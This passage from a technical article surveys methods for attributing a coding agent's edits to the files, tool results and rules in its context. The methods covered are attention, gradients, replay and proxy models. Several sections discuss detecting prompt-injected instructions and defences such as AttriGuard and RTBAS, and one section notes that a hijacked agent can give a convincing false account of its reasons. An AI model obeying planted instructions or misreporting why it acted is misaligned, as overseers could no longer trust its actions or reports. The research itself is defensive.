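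NeuroTaint follows only data from tools on a list of untrusted sources, which starts with common agent tools and which users can add to. A provenance record for ordinary coding would need more labels, because any file might turn out to be wrong. The labels should also name the file's version. Suppose the agent saves "The server port is 8443" to memory, and a week later someone changes `PORT` in `config.py` to 9443. If the note's label names the old version of the file, a program can find the outdated note and every script that the agent has since based on it. The attribution has to be accurate when the agent saves the note, because a note labeled with every file in its session passes all those labels on to each later session that retrieves it.

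Subagents divide the context in a similar way. The main agent sends a task to a second agent, which reads files in its own context and returns a report. If a subagent reads `config.py` and reports that the port is 8443, the main agent can write the edit without seeing the file. The harness starts the subagent and delivers the report, so it can link the two agents' records without estimating anything. Only the influence of the files on the report, and of the report on the main agent's edit, needs to be estimated.

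Influence also passes from the main agent to the subagent through the task description. If the main agent reads the port number in `config.py` and writes "Update the deployment script to use port 8443", the subagent's script depends on `config.py` even though the subagent never opened it. The record therefore needs edges from the task description to whatever the main agent had read before writing it. There is little evidence on how accurately any method would find these edges. Tang and colleagues' benchmark excludes long-term memory and multi-agent sessions, and Cai and colleagues designed their 30 cases themselves.

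## Reading attention and gradients inside the model

The methods so far change the context, or reveal it piece by piece, and check how probable the recorded edit remains. Anyone with the model's weights can also examine how the model computes that probability. Attention weights show how much each later token draws on each earlier one, and gradients show how much the output would respond to a small change in an input. Computing both takes one or a few passes over the recorded text.

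### What the two signals measure

A language model processes text in layers and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is done on each token separately. Attention carries information between tokens, using many heads in parallel. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 in total.

To update token *t*, a head compares a query vector computed from *t* with a key vector computed from each token up to and including *t*. It then turns the comparisons into weights:

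*a*(*t*, *i*) = exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies each of a third set of vectors, the values, by its weight and passes the sum to token *t*. Just before the model writes the first `PORT`, one head might put 60% of its weight on that name in `config.py`, 30% on the first token of the prompt, and the rest on everything else. Many heads put a large weight on the first token regardless of the text, so the 30% means little.

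The gradient of the edit's log-probability measures how fast the log-probability would change if the embeddings of `config.py` changed slightly. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every token in the prompt. A simple score for a file sums the absolute values over its tokens.

### Learning which heads to trust

Some attention heads show more clearly than others which inputs the model used. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the model Phi-3.5-mini reads a football report and answers that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 puts high weights on 27, 21 and 25, the distances of his three field goals. Two other heads put high weights on seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all heads mixes the useful head with hundreds of others, which may be why average attention worked on one model and failed on another in the ContextCite tests.

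Their method, AT2, gives each head *h* a coefficient *θ*ₕ:

score(*s*) = Σₕ *θ*ₕ × *A*ₕ(*s*)

*A*ₕ(*s*) is the total weight that head *h* puts on the tokens of source *s*, averaged over the output tokens. To set the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran each of 2,000 training examples 32 times, removing a random half of the context each time. They then chose the coefficients for which the summed scores of the remaining sources best predicted the output's probability. AT2 is in effect a version of ContextCite that does the fitting in advance.

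Training takes 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite needs to attribute 2,000 writes at 32 runs each. After that, attributing a new write requires only its attention weights. Even when the program had to recompute the weights from saved intermediate results, this took less than half as long as one forward pass.

AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as ContextCite with many runs, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. It also beat the simple gradient score throughout. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task at hand, which matters for coding agents because few people have removal data from their own sessions. But AT2 learns to predict removal effects, so if it detects an influence that removal misses, it does so by accident.

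### Attention spread over several sources

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses another fault in average attention. The attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often punctuation such as full stops, and the weights on the rest are mostly noise. The method therefore averages only the *K* highest weights in each passage.

The second fault appears when several passages could each have led to the same output. If *m* tokens have identical keys, a head must give them equal weights, so none can get more than 1/*m*. Wang and colleagues prove a more general bound for tokens whose keys are merely similar. Five copies of a planted instruction can therefore each look unimportant. AttnTrace draws random subsets of the passages, runs the model on each subset with the recorded output, and averages the attention scores. A subset holds fewer copies, so each one gets more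 attention.

On one set of questions, AttnTrace found 95% of the planted malicious texts, compared with 80% for the search method TracLLM, which several of the same researchers developed. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per output, while TracLLM took more than 100. Like TracLLM, AttnTrace returns a fixed number of passages, and the test had about as many planted texts as that number. The result therefore shows that AttnTrace ranks passages well, but not that it can tell when a passage had no influence.

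### The dependency screen in RTBAS

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines attention with gradients to protect agents that use tools. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight, then sums the absolute values of these products over all heads and layers. The result approximates how much less likely the output would become if a given input token were hidden from the model. A head that puts a lot of weight on a token but has no effect on the output adds almost nothing to the sum, because its gradient is near zero.

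A small neural network then predicts which regions of the context the output depends on. Its input is the sum, mean and four quantiles of each region's token scores, with the regions in order. Zhong and colleagues trained it on 40 labelled cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

RTBAS can tolerate this error rate because, before the model acts, it hides every region whose security label is stricter than the combined labels of the regions the screen selected. A mistake by the screen may then hide something the agent needed or cause an unnecessary request for confirmation, but it can't let hidden data through. A provenance record that stored the screen's selections would lack this protection.

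### What Geometric Information Flow proves

Geometric Information Flow, or GIF, is the June 2026 method that measures how many bits the next token would reveal about a small random disturbance of a source's embeddings. Štorek and colleagues estimate this flow by following the disturbance through the model with three matrices. *J* describes how the model's final vector moves when the embeddings move slightly. *W* turns that movement into changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ, where *p* holds the next-token probabilities, measures how far those changes shift the probabilities. With *τ* for the variance of the disturbance and *I* for the identity matrix, the estimate is

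½ log det(*I* + *τM*), where *M* = *J*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*FWJ*

The main theorem says that the true flow is at most this estimate plus an error that shrinks faster than *τ*. The proof has three steps:

1. The true flow is the average divergence between the disturbed predictions and their own mean. Measuring the divergence from the model's original prediction instead can only give a larger number.
2. For a small disturbance *u*, that divergence is approximately ½*u*ᵀ*Mu*. Its average over random disturbances is *τ*/2 times the sum of the diagonal entries of *M*.
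3. This average differs from the estimate by an amount of order *τ*², which is negligible when *τ* is small.

The theorem, which the proof checker Lean has verified, assumes that the model responds smoothly near the recorded prompt. It doesn't establish how small *τ* must be, and nobody can make such a small change to a real file. Changing 8443 to 9443 replaces one token embedding with another that may be far away, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large effect from a source with a tiny estimate.

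Exact calculation would need thousands of backward passes per output token, so Štorek and colleagues estimate the flow from a few random probes, each of which pushes a random vector through the model and back. By their formula, getting within 50% of the correct value with 99% probability takes 82 probes. Ranking the sources takes far fewer probes. On 150 tokens from agent tool calls, scores estimated from a single probe had a rank correlation of 0.957 with the exact scores.

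GIF was tested on three benchmarks of attacks and privacy leaks, with six models acting as agents. The test was whether the share of the five top-ranked tokens that came from planted instructions or private data separated the sessions that broke the rules from those that didn't. Averaged over the models, GIF's AUROC was 0.75, 0.84 and 0.64 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.56, 0.53 and 0.54 for RTBAS's scores. An ordinary gradient of the chosen token's score reached 0.73, 0.84 and 0.61, so most of GIF's advantage over RTBAS came simply from using gradients.

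GIF was more precise than attention in one case, where an agent turned a user's private notes into a public comment that named a neighbour but left out a home address. Last-layer attention still assigned 9% to the address, while GIF assigned it zero.

### Four results about attention

In *Sightline*, Xu and colleagues work out what either signal can establish about a recorded call. They checked all their proofs in Lean.

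A small change in one token can affect another only through attention. A token *s* can affect a head's output at a later token in two ways. Its value is added to the output in proportion to its attention weight *a*. Its key affects the weights, and a small change in the key changes the token's own weight in proportion to *a*(1 − *a*) and every other weight in proportion to *a* times that weight. Both effects carry the factor *a*, so a head that gives *s* no weight passes on no small change in it. The same reasoning applies layer by layer and covers indirect routes, such as a file that affects the agent's remark, which then affects the edit. It doesn't cover hybrid models, in which some layers carry information forward in a running state. A token can make such a layer discard what earlier tokens left there, which changes later output even if nothing reads that token.

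However, strong attention to a file does not prove that the model used it. A head may put nearly all its weight on a file and then multiply the result by zero, or a second head may cancel the first. Suppose head A gives weight 0.6 to the changelog and 0.4 to `config.py`, and head C attends only to the changelog and writes −0.6 times what head A would write if it did the same. The changelog's contributions cancel and only the contribution from `config.py` survives, although both heads give the changelog more weight. Any score that only goes up with attention wrongly ranks the changelog above `config.py`.

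Weak attention also doesn't prove that an input went unused, because a file's content helps determine how much attention it gets. For example, a head might respond strongly to the word "deprecated" next to a constant. Because `config.py` doesn't contain the word, the head would give the file almost no weight. If the word had been there, the head would have attended to it and the model might have imported something else. In Xu and colleagues' constructed example, the weight is about two billionths in the recorded call, yet changing the content flips the output. They found no such case in practice. On Qwen3-8B, each of the 11,746 inputs that reached the output got a weight of 0.01 or more from at least 11 heads, and typically from more than 1,000.

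The fourth result is that the gradient for a source shrinks as the recorded token's probability *p* approaches 1, even if the source is what made the token so likely. The gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the token scores has a size of at most √2 × (1 − *p*), and the gradient for a source is this multiplied by the source's effect on the scores. The limit is 0.71 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.014 at *p* = 0.99. GIF's matrix *F* shrinks in the same way. Such high probabilities are common, since Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens on about one in five of its outputs. Attention weights don't have this problem because the model computes them before it turns scores into probabilities.

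### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued for years about whether attention explains anything. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients and can often be manipulated without changing the output much. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*.

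Xu and colleagues reply that the dispute is about importance, whereas their first result is about flow. This is a fair defence. If two different patterns of attention give the same output, an upper limit based on attention can be loose, but it still holds. Such a limit is little use for deciding which edges to record, though, because nearly every source gets some attention. Sightline uses a trained classifier for this instead, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the argument for the classifier has to come from tests.

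### How Sightline scores a source

Sightline's evidence is the reading mass, the total weight that a head puts on a source's tokens when the model is about to produce a given output token. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model once on the recorded prompt and output, using teacher forcing.
2. For each head and source, compute the average reading mass over the output tokens, its peak, and the average as a share of the head's weight on the whole prompt. The share leaves out the prompt's first token.
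3. Take logarithms of these numbers and feed them to a logistic regression, which multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up.
4. Report the source as reaching the output if the sum is above a cut-off.

The peak is meant to catch a single important read. Suppose the edit has 40 tokens, and a head puts 0.6 of its weight on `config.py` at the position just before the first `PORT` and 0.01 at every other position. The average is only 0.025, but the peak is 0.6.

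On Qwen3-8B, the regression uses three numbers for each of 1,152 attention heads, or 3,456 features per source. Xu and colleagues trained it on 4,781 input-output pairs labelled by language-model judges. Its weights can be negative, so it can count attention from some heads as evidence that a source was not used. When the researchers forced the score to rise with every head's attention, the AUROC on development data fell from 96.5 to about 92.

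In one Sightline example, a prompt contains a delimiter and a user's query that determines a short answer. The model reads both. Sightline scores the query +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

Sightline measures only direct reading, in which an output token attends to the source itself. On Qwen3-8B, direct reading typically accounted for 71% of the effect of removing an input, and adding routes through one intermediate token didn't improve accuracy.

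### The November 2026 comparison

The attention and gradient methods were evaluated with the same test on open-source programs as the removal methods. Xu and colleagues trained every learned part on the older calls, which share no repositories with the 2,103 test families. The table gives the range over the four open models. The last column covers only the 20% of outputs on which the model was most confident.

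| Method | Macro-F1 | AUROC, most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 90.9–96.0 |
| RTBAS | 72.9–74.1 | 82.8–88.5 |
| AT2 | 71.3–75.9 | 87.9–89.4 |
| AttnTrace | 65.2–70.3 | 78.6–86.3 |
| GIF, first 32 output tokens | 59.6–67.8 | 62.5–75.3 |
| GIF, next token only | 47.0–61.3 | 49.2–65.0 |

Replacement, the strongest of the older methods, scored 4.5 to 6.2 points below Sightline on the three pure transformers. On the hybrid Nemotron model, where Sightline can read only 4 of the 42 layers, the gap was 2.4 points and could have been due to chance. When the prompt contained two extra copies of a value, Sightline's AUROC stayed at 99 or above, while leave-one-out's fell sharply.

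A classifier that saw only the number of inputs and the lengths of the prompt, input and output scored 64.0–65.6, about as well as AttnTrace on three of the four models. Attention averaged over all heads, even with AttnTrace's corrections, is therefore a weak indicator of whether a given input had any influence.

Part of Sightline's lead comes from its training labels, which directly mark what the test measures. AT2 improved to 75.8–81.0 when Xu and colleagues fitted it to the same labels. But all seven competing methods still trailed Sightline by at least 3.2 points when given both the labels and the length information. Averaging the heads within each layer lowered Sightline's score by 6.6 to 13.7 points, so the separate heads carry useful signal.

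GIF beat RTBAS in Štorek and colleagues' tests but lost to it in Xu and colleagues' tests, probably because the tasks differed. Štorek and colleagues ranked single tokens in sessions where planted text competed with ordinary text. Xu and colleagues trained RTBAS's network on their own labels and asked for a yes or no about each input, often for short, confident outputs, where GIF's signal weakens.

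Sightline found all 476 planted values that the outputs repeated, a test that doesn't depend on judges. AttnTrace found 34–76% of them and RTBAS 42–77%, depending on the model. On Qwen3-8B, Sightline also reported 79.8% of the 84 influences that didn't show up with one replacement value but did with another.

The judges' labels are the only evidence of control influence. If the judges tend to mark rules like the one in `AGENTS.md` as unused, the regression will learn to do the same, and the test will count its mistakes as correct.

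Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call on one graphics processor. AT2 and AttnTrace took about the same time or less, the removal methods and RTBAS took 1.5 to 2.8 times as long, and GIF took 7 to 14 times as long. Recording the same numbers while Qwen3-8B wrote its output added about 2% to the generation time.

### Long agent contexts

In the earlier example of a long session with 25 writes, one pass per write processes 2.5 million tokens instead of 160 million. A provider that records the attention weights as the agent works needs no extra pass. Storage isn't an obstacle either, because Sightline keeps only the average and the peak for each pair of component and head. With 130 components in the context and 1,152 heads, that is about 300,000 numbers per write.

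Accuracy in such a session is unknown. The test calls had few inputs, and the paper's one agent test averaged about four per tool call. A head's weights add up to 1, so each file's share tends to fall as the context fills up. A regression trained on short prompts could therefore miss true sources in long ones. Some heads may still pick out the one relevant line among thousands, but nobody has measured how many do.

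The inputs were also reconstructed, because running thousands of programs would have needed their keys, services and users. A language model read the surrounding code and proposed a plausible value for each slot. Three of the researchers judged 95 of 100 values plausible, and 96–98% of the labels stayed the same when other models proposed the values. This supports the results for calls of that kind, but real tool results in a coding session can be much longer and messier, such as a test log with hundreds of lines of which one matters.

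The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the leading coding agents. Larger models have more heads and may use them differently, so each needs its own regression and labelled calls.

Finally, as with removal, an analyst has to chain direct readings when influence passes through the agent's own words. If the edit copies `PORT` from the agent's earlier remark, Sightline would report the remark, and the analyst would need a second reading, of the call that produced the remark, to find `config.py`.

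## Attribution without access to the model that acted

Most of the methods described so far need the acting model's attention weights, its gradients, or the probability it gives to the recorded edit. But most deployed agents run on models whose owners keep the weights on their own servers, take in prompts, and send back text. An analyst with a recorded session from such an agent can still compare texts, ask the agent what it used, call the model again, or have an open model read the session.

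### What the interfaces return

Scoring a recorded edit requires log-probabilities for text that the analyst supplies. Judging by their documentation and developer forums, none of the three best-known providers returns these for its newest models.

OpenAI's archived guide *Using logprobs* (2023) covers log-probabilities only for the tokens a model outputs and a few likely alternatives at each position. Reasoning models don't return even those. According to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a request produces the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer gets log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 by turning reasoning off.

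Google has withdrawn logprobs from its newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro returned none when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them, and that this is intended.

Developers can call Anthropic's models through OpenAI's software, but *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of Anthropic's documentation, lists the log-probability field as always empty. The English version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the service silently ignores most unsupported fields, so a program that asks for log-probabilities may not get an error.

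These limits rule out leave-one-out, ContextCite, temporal gain and every other method that uses teacher forcing on the acting model. Log-probabilities for new output can't replace teacher forcing, because the model may write a different edit, and turning reasoning off to get them changes the model being tested.

Many interfaces also hide some or all of the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If the agent in the example session noted there that the README confirmed the port, that note may be the only trace of the README's influence, and the analyst can't use it because it isn't in the log.

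### Comparing the write with the sources

Comparing texts needs only the log. NeuroTaint, from Cai and colleagues, makes four comparisons in order of cost and stops when one succeeds:

1. It adds a unique code to each tool result as it arrives. If the code turns up in a later tool call, the model copied from that result.
2. It finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
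3. It converts both texts into embeddings, here one list of numbers for a whole text, and measures how similar they are. The cut-off is 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from documents or memory.
4. It splits a long source into chunks of a few sentences and compares each chunk with the write, because one relevant paragraph barely affects the embedding of a whole web page.

The code has to be in place before the run, so it can't help with an old session, but the second comparison can. Suppose the write consists of two new lines, `from config import PORT` and `connect(HOST, PORT)`, which total 43 characters with the line break. The table counts only unbroken runs of characters. Allowing gaps would raise every ratio.

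| Source | Longest run shared with the edit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| `config.py`: `PORT = 8443` | "PORT" | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| Test log | "connect(HOST, " | 14/43 = 0.33 |
| `AGENTS.md`: "Read settings from constants…" | "from con" | 8/43 = 0.19 |
| Changelog: "Fixed CSV import bug" | " import " | 8/43 = 0.19 |
| User's request | "connect" | 7/43 = 0.16 |
| README: "listens on port 8443" | "port " | 5/43 = 0.12 |

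Everything except the README passes the cut-off of 0.15. `AGENTS.md` and the changelog match only because of coincidental similarities in spelling. Raising the cut-off to 0.2 removes both, so the record would lose a true influence along with a spurious one. Embeddings detect rewording better. They would probably connect a commit message to the test log it summarised, but they could miss the link between a rule and the line of code that obeys it, because the two don't have to resemble each other.

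On Cai and colleagues' benchmark, NeuroTaint found all 75 flows that left a code, a copied string or a matching fragment, and 75 of the 85 in which the agent had reworded the source. Most of its false alarms were cases where the output covered the same topic as the source or stated something the model already knew.

Xu and colleagues tested plain string matching on the calls from open-source programs. Its Macro-F1 was about 70, compared with about 47 for linking everything and 81–87 for Sightline.

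### Asking the agent what it used

An agent can list its own sources using a few dozen tokens per write. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents find relevant code, requires the agent to declare which code it considers essential for a patch before submitting it. The benchmark covers 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories. For each task, experienced developers worked back from a correct patch and marked the code that someone would need in order to write it.

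Four models from 2025 ran in the same simple agent. On average, their final contexts contained 59–72% of the files that the developers had marked, and 67–75% of the files in those contexts were marked. The models had more trouble identifying individual lines. GPT-5 submitted 61% of the marked lines, but only 30% of the lines it submitted were marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted 31% of the marked lines, and 53% of the lines it submitted were marked.

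These figures measure relevance, since the developers marked what the task needed, which may differ from what the model used. The benchmark also reports a "usage drop" of 0.179 for GPT-5 and up to 0.435 for the other models, interpreted there as relevant code that the agent inspected but did not use in the patch. The agent itself chose what to list in the final context, so some of that code may have influenced the patch without being listed.

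The evidence on faithfulness is less encouraging. In the citation tests described earlier, models cited documents that had not influenced their answers, which would produce spurious edges. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, a hint influenced the reasoning without being mentioned in it, which would cause edges to be missed. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent controlled by injected text can produce a convincing justification for what it did, so its account is least reliable after an attack, when an investigator most needs it.

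If the agent declares its sources before the edit, the declaration becomes part of the context, and naming `AGENTS.md` may remind the model to follow the rule. If it declares them afterwards, it can look at the finished edit and pick files that seem to explain it. The declared sources are therefore more useful as candidates to test than as edges to store.

### Calling the model again

A fresh call gives evidence about the acting model itself. The analyst takes the exact prompt of the sixth call, replaces one source with neutral text, sends the prompt, and checks whether the model requests the same edit. The program doesn't have to carry out the edit, so the analyst needs no copy of the working directory. The model also generates its hidden reasoning again, so the test covers influence that passes through reasoning within that call. Like removal, the test misses influence that passed through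 the agent's earlier remarks.

AttriGuard uses this test to block attacks while an agent is running. For each tool call that the agent proposes, it runs the model again on a version of the context in which outside content has lost its power to give orders but keeps its facts. If the call doesn't recur, AttriGuard treats it as the work of an attacker. Three design choices make the comparison meaningful:

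- The second run keeps the recorded earlier actions. Otherwise harmless differences in planning would build up until the two runs were no longer comparable.
- The program prepares several versions of the outside content, from lightly to heavily weakened, because heavy editing removes facts the task needs and light editing leaves subtle instructions in place.
- Two calls count as the same if they have the same purpose, even if the wording differs.

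In tests with four models on two benchmarks, no standard attack succeeded against AttriGuard. The defence reduced the agents' usefulness by about 3% and roughly doubled their token use. Attackers who knew the defence and could optimise against it succeeded in 6.6% of attempts with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against competing defences.

AttriGuard weakens all the outside content at once, so its result can't show which file led to a call. It also misses files that only supply facts. In the example session, the agent would probably make the same edit without any instructions from `config.py`, even though the name `PORT` came from that file. For a provenance record, the analyst has to neutralise one source at a time, removing its facts as well as its instructions.

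### How many calls a test needs

The same prompt can lead to different edits. Shah notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely token, because rounding depends on which other requests the server is processing. Some leading models don't accept a temperature setting. So if a single call with `AGENTS.md` neutralised produces a different edit from the recorded one, that is only weak evidence that the file influenced the original edit.

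Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about what caused an agent's behaviour needs a control, in which the same agent continues from the same state with its history unedited. One of the history edits they list, replacing a passage with inert text of the same length, suits this test well because only the content changes.

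Their experiment shows why the control has to match the original run. They restored snapshots of an agent's environment in which tools failed at random. Five copies of each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 test states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 states at a 20% rate. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed the differences. Replaying one model call avoids this problem because no tools run, but continuing the session from that point does not.

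For the example edit, suppose the model uses the name `PORT` in 95% of calls with the original prompt and in 60% with the rule in `AGENTS.md` neutralised. At the usual 5% error level, an analyst needs about 20 calls with each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These are invented but typical results:

| Prompt | Edits that use `PORT` | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
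| Original | 19 of 20 | 76–99% |
| `AGENTS.md` neutralised | 12 of 20 | 39–78% |
| `config.py` neutralised | 1 of 20 | 1–24% |
| Changelog neutralised | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |

The third column gives Wilson intervals, which Shah's tool also reports. They work better than the simplest textbook formula when samples are small or rates are near 0 or 100%. `config.py` clearly mattered. For `AGENTS.md` the two intervals overlap slightly, but the difference of 35 points has its own interval of about 9 to 57 points, which excludes zero. The changelog's difference of 5 points is well within chance, though 20 calls can't exclude an effect of up to about 25 points.

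Testing all 40 sources in a context would take 40 × 20 calls plus 20 for the control, or 820 calls for a single write. For the earlier example session of 25 writes and 200,000 tokens, replay would use about 2 billion tokens, roughly 13 times as many as 64 teacher-forced runs per write. Replay uses so many more because each call yields one sample, whereas a teacher-forced run gives the probability itself. Leave-one-out can detect a drop from 0.90 to 0.89 with one extra forward pass, while detecting it by sampling would take about 15,000 calls with each prompt.

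The 5% error level applies to each source separately, so if 3 of the 40 sources influenced the write, about 2 of the other 37 would also appear to have done so. Like removal, replay can miss a source's influence when another source repeats the same fact.

### Asking a judge instead of replaying

NeuroTaint avoids most of this computation. If its text comparisons find nothing, it replaces the suspect source with a placeholder such as "No relevant information found" and prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call. The model outputs yes or no with a confidence level, which Cai and colleagues say should not be read as a calibrated probability. These prompts averaged 457 tokens.

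This check found 37 of the 40 cases of control influence in the benchmark. Over all 400 scenarios, each run five times with a majority vote, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 true flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 of 0.928. An older method that relied mainly on whether a path existed from a source to an action had an F1 of 0.522.

Like the judges who labelled Sightline's data, this judge never runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to such evidence because a label assigned by reading a transcript can't distinguish causation from correlation. The benchmark's labels don't settle the matter either, because they describe how Cai and colleagues designed each scenario. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, recall fell to 0.547, at least partly because the model resisted some attacks that the labels still counted as flows.

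The check can also miss influences because, as Cai and colleagues describe it, it consults the judge only when the text comparisons find no match in the write. The example edit copies `PORT` from `config.py`, so the check would never reach `AGENTS.md`. That is acceptable for a security alarm, which needs only one reason to trigger, but a provenance record must include all the influences.

### An open model that reads the session

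When the acting model's owner withholds its gradients and attention weights, an auditor can use those of an open model instead. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses models of 2 to 3 billion parameters as proxies. Because one edit contains several decisions, the method also includes the auditor's question in the input.

The benchmark A3Bench has 1,396 questions about the actions of agents, mostly in simulated customer service. Each question is about which policy governed an action, where one of its parameters came from, which earlier failure affected it, or what led to an unsafe action. For example, when an airline agent cancels a reservation, the source for the choice of action is a sentence in the airline's policy, and the source for the reservation number is the customer's message. The annotation for each question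 gives one source and the steps that carried its content forward to the action.

To answer a question, the proxy method works as follows:

1. A template turns the question into an alternative action that lacks the feature in question. For "Where did `PORT` come from?", the alternative would be to make the edit without committing to that name.
2. The proxy reads the recorded session followed by a choice between the real action and the alternative, labelled A and B. The program computes the margin, which is the proxy's score for the real action's label minus its score for the other. It then swaps the labels and averages the two margins, so that a preference for one letter cancels out.
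3. One backward pass gives the gradient of the average margin for every token in the session. A token's sensitivity *a* is the sum of the absolute values of its gradient.
4. The program multiplies *a* by exp(*R*/*τ*), where *R* is the similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the question's main words, and *τ* sets how much that similarity counts.
5. It adds up the results for each step of the session, divides by the square root of the number of tokens, and ranks the steps.

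The full system uses three proxies. If they all rank the same step first, the system returns that step. Otherwise a 4-billion-parameter model chooses from the top three steps of each ranking.

On 1,041 held-out questions about sessions in which GPT-4.1 was the agent, the system named the annotated source 64.5% of the time. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the whole session and did so 60.4% of the time. The proxies took 7.4 seconds per question, compared with 14.1 for Claude. The lead in accuracy is small and might not hold against newer judges. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to propose the annotations, which people then checked, but did not test it as a judge.

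The average conceals large differences between kinds of question:

| Question | Proxy system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this parameter come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure affected the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The result for policies is encouraging because text matching misses rules such as the one in `AGENTS.md`. The result for parameters is poor. In 73% of the parameter errors, the system picked a later mention of the value instead of the step that introduced it. For instance, a customer-service agent found a ZIP code in an old order, and the system pointed to a later update that reused it. In the longer version of the example session, it might credit the agent's remark about the port instead of `config.py`. The score for parameters rose to 51.5%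 when the 4-billion-parameter model chose every time from the top five of each ranking.

The rankings depend on the question. Liu and colleagues varied only the question for the same session and action, and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right source always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. It was 0.671 with the original question, 0.510 with a vague one and 0.355 with a question about something else. When they scored the answers to the unrelated question against that question's own source, it was 0.695.

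### Why another model's reading can be informative

A proxy's gradients describe only its own response to the text, not the response of the model that acted. Sightline's theorem about attention likewise applies only to the model whose attention it reads. Some agreement between the proxy and the model that acted is still likely, because language models learn from similar text and so tend to assign high probability to the same continuations for the same reasons. Many influences are also visible in the text itself. For example, any competent model that reads `PORT = 8443` and then an import of `PORT` will connect the two.

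Xu and colleagues tested Sightline without access to the acting model by treating each of their four open models in turn as closed and having the other three read its recorded calls, which gave twelve pairs. The reading model used its own regression and cut-off and needed no labels from the closed model. Macro-F1 was between 4.2 points lower and 3.2 points higher than when the acting model read its own calls, and 0.4 points lower on average. Each of the three pure transformers scored higher on Nemotron's calls than Nemotron did itself. Nemotron is a hybrid model, and Sightline can read only a few of its layers.

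The stand-ins for closed models had at most 8 billion parameters and ran with reasoning switched off. A leading model that reasons at length before each edit differs much more from its reader model, and no one has run the equivalent test on such a model.

Both sets of results also depend on labels that readers of the transcript assigned. Liu and colleagues state that their annotations describe the visible history and are not causal claims about the acting model's computation. In a smaller test with an open acting model, Qwen3.5-9B, two Granite models were worse than Qwen at reproducing its actions but better at finding the annotated sources. Liu and colleagues conclude that a proxy needn't behave like the model it explains. The result also suggests that a method can score well on the benchmark by finding a plausible source, whether or not the acting model relied on it.

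The AttriBoT tests described earlier provide better evidence of shared causes. In those tests, a small Llama model's removal scores correlated closely with those of a much larger Llama model. Proxies from other model families did somewhat worse.

A proxy is most likely to give wrong attributions where its default behavior differs from the acting model's. Suppose the acting model imports constants whether or not a rule tells it to, while the proxy writes literal numbers unless told to import constants. The proxy would then attribute the import to `AGENTS.md`, even though the acting model would have imported the constant without the rule. A proxy also can't show whether the acting model used the README to confirm the port.

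An analyst can use a proxy to choose which steps to test by replay. In the A3Bench tests, a single proxy ranked the annotated source among its top five steps for 81–87% of the questions. Replaying the call with each of those five neutralised, plus a control, takes 120 calls at 20 per prompt instead of 820. The acting model's own behaviour supports each edge that survives, but a source that the proxy ranks below fifth is never tested.

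## Choosing a threshold with a known miss rate

Attribution methods give each source a score, but a provenance record either includes a derivation edge from that source or doesn't. Someone has to choose a cut-off, the minimum score for recording an edge. Raising the cut-off reduces spurious edges but misses more real ones, so reducing both errors requires a better scoring method.

A good ranking doesn't show where the cut-off belongs. Even if a method ranks the six sources of the `client.py` edit correctly, with the changelog last, the order doesn't show whether the edit depended on the top three or the top five, and the next write may have a single source. Attribution scores also mean different things in different methods. Štorek and colleagues therefore compare rankings over every possible cut-off instead of picking one, but a recorder has to pick one.

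In a clean-up after a bad file, a missed edge does more harm than a spurious one. It therefore makes sense to fix a tolerable miss rate, such as 1%, and discard as many spurious edges as that rate allows. Choosing the threshold with the best Macro-F1 on older data, as in the comparisons described earlier, ignores this difference in harm and provides no stated miss rate.

### Calibrating on known influences

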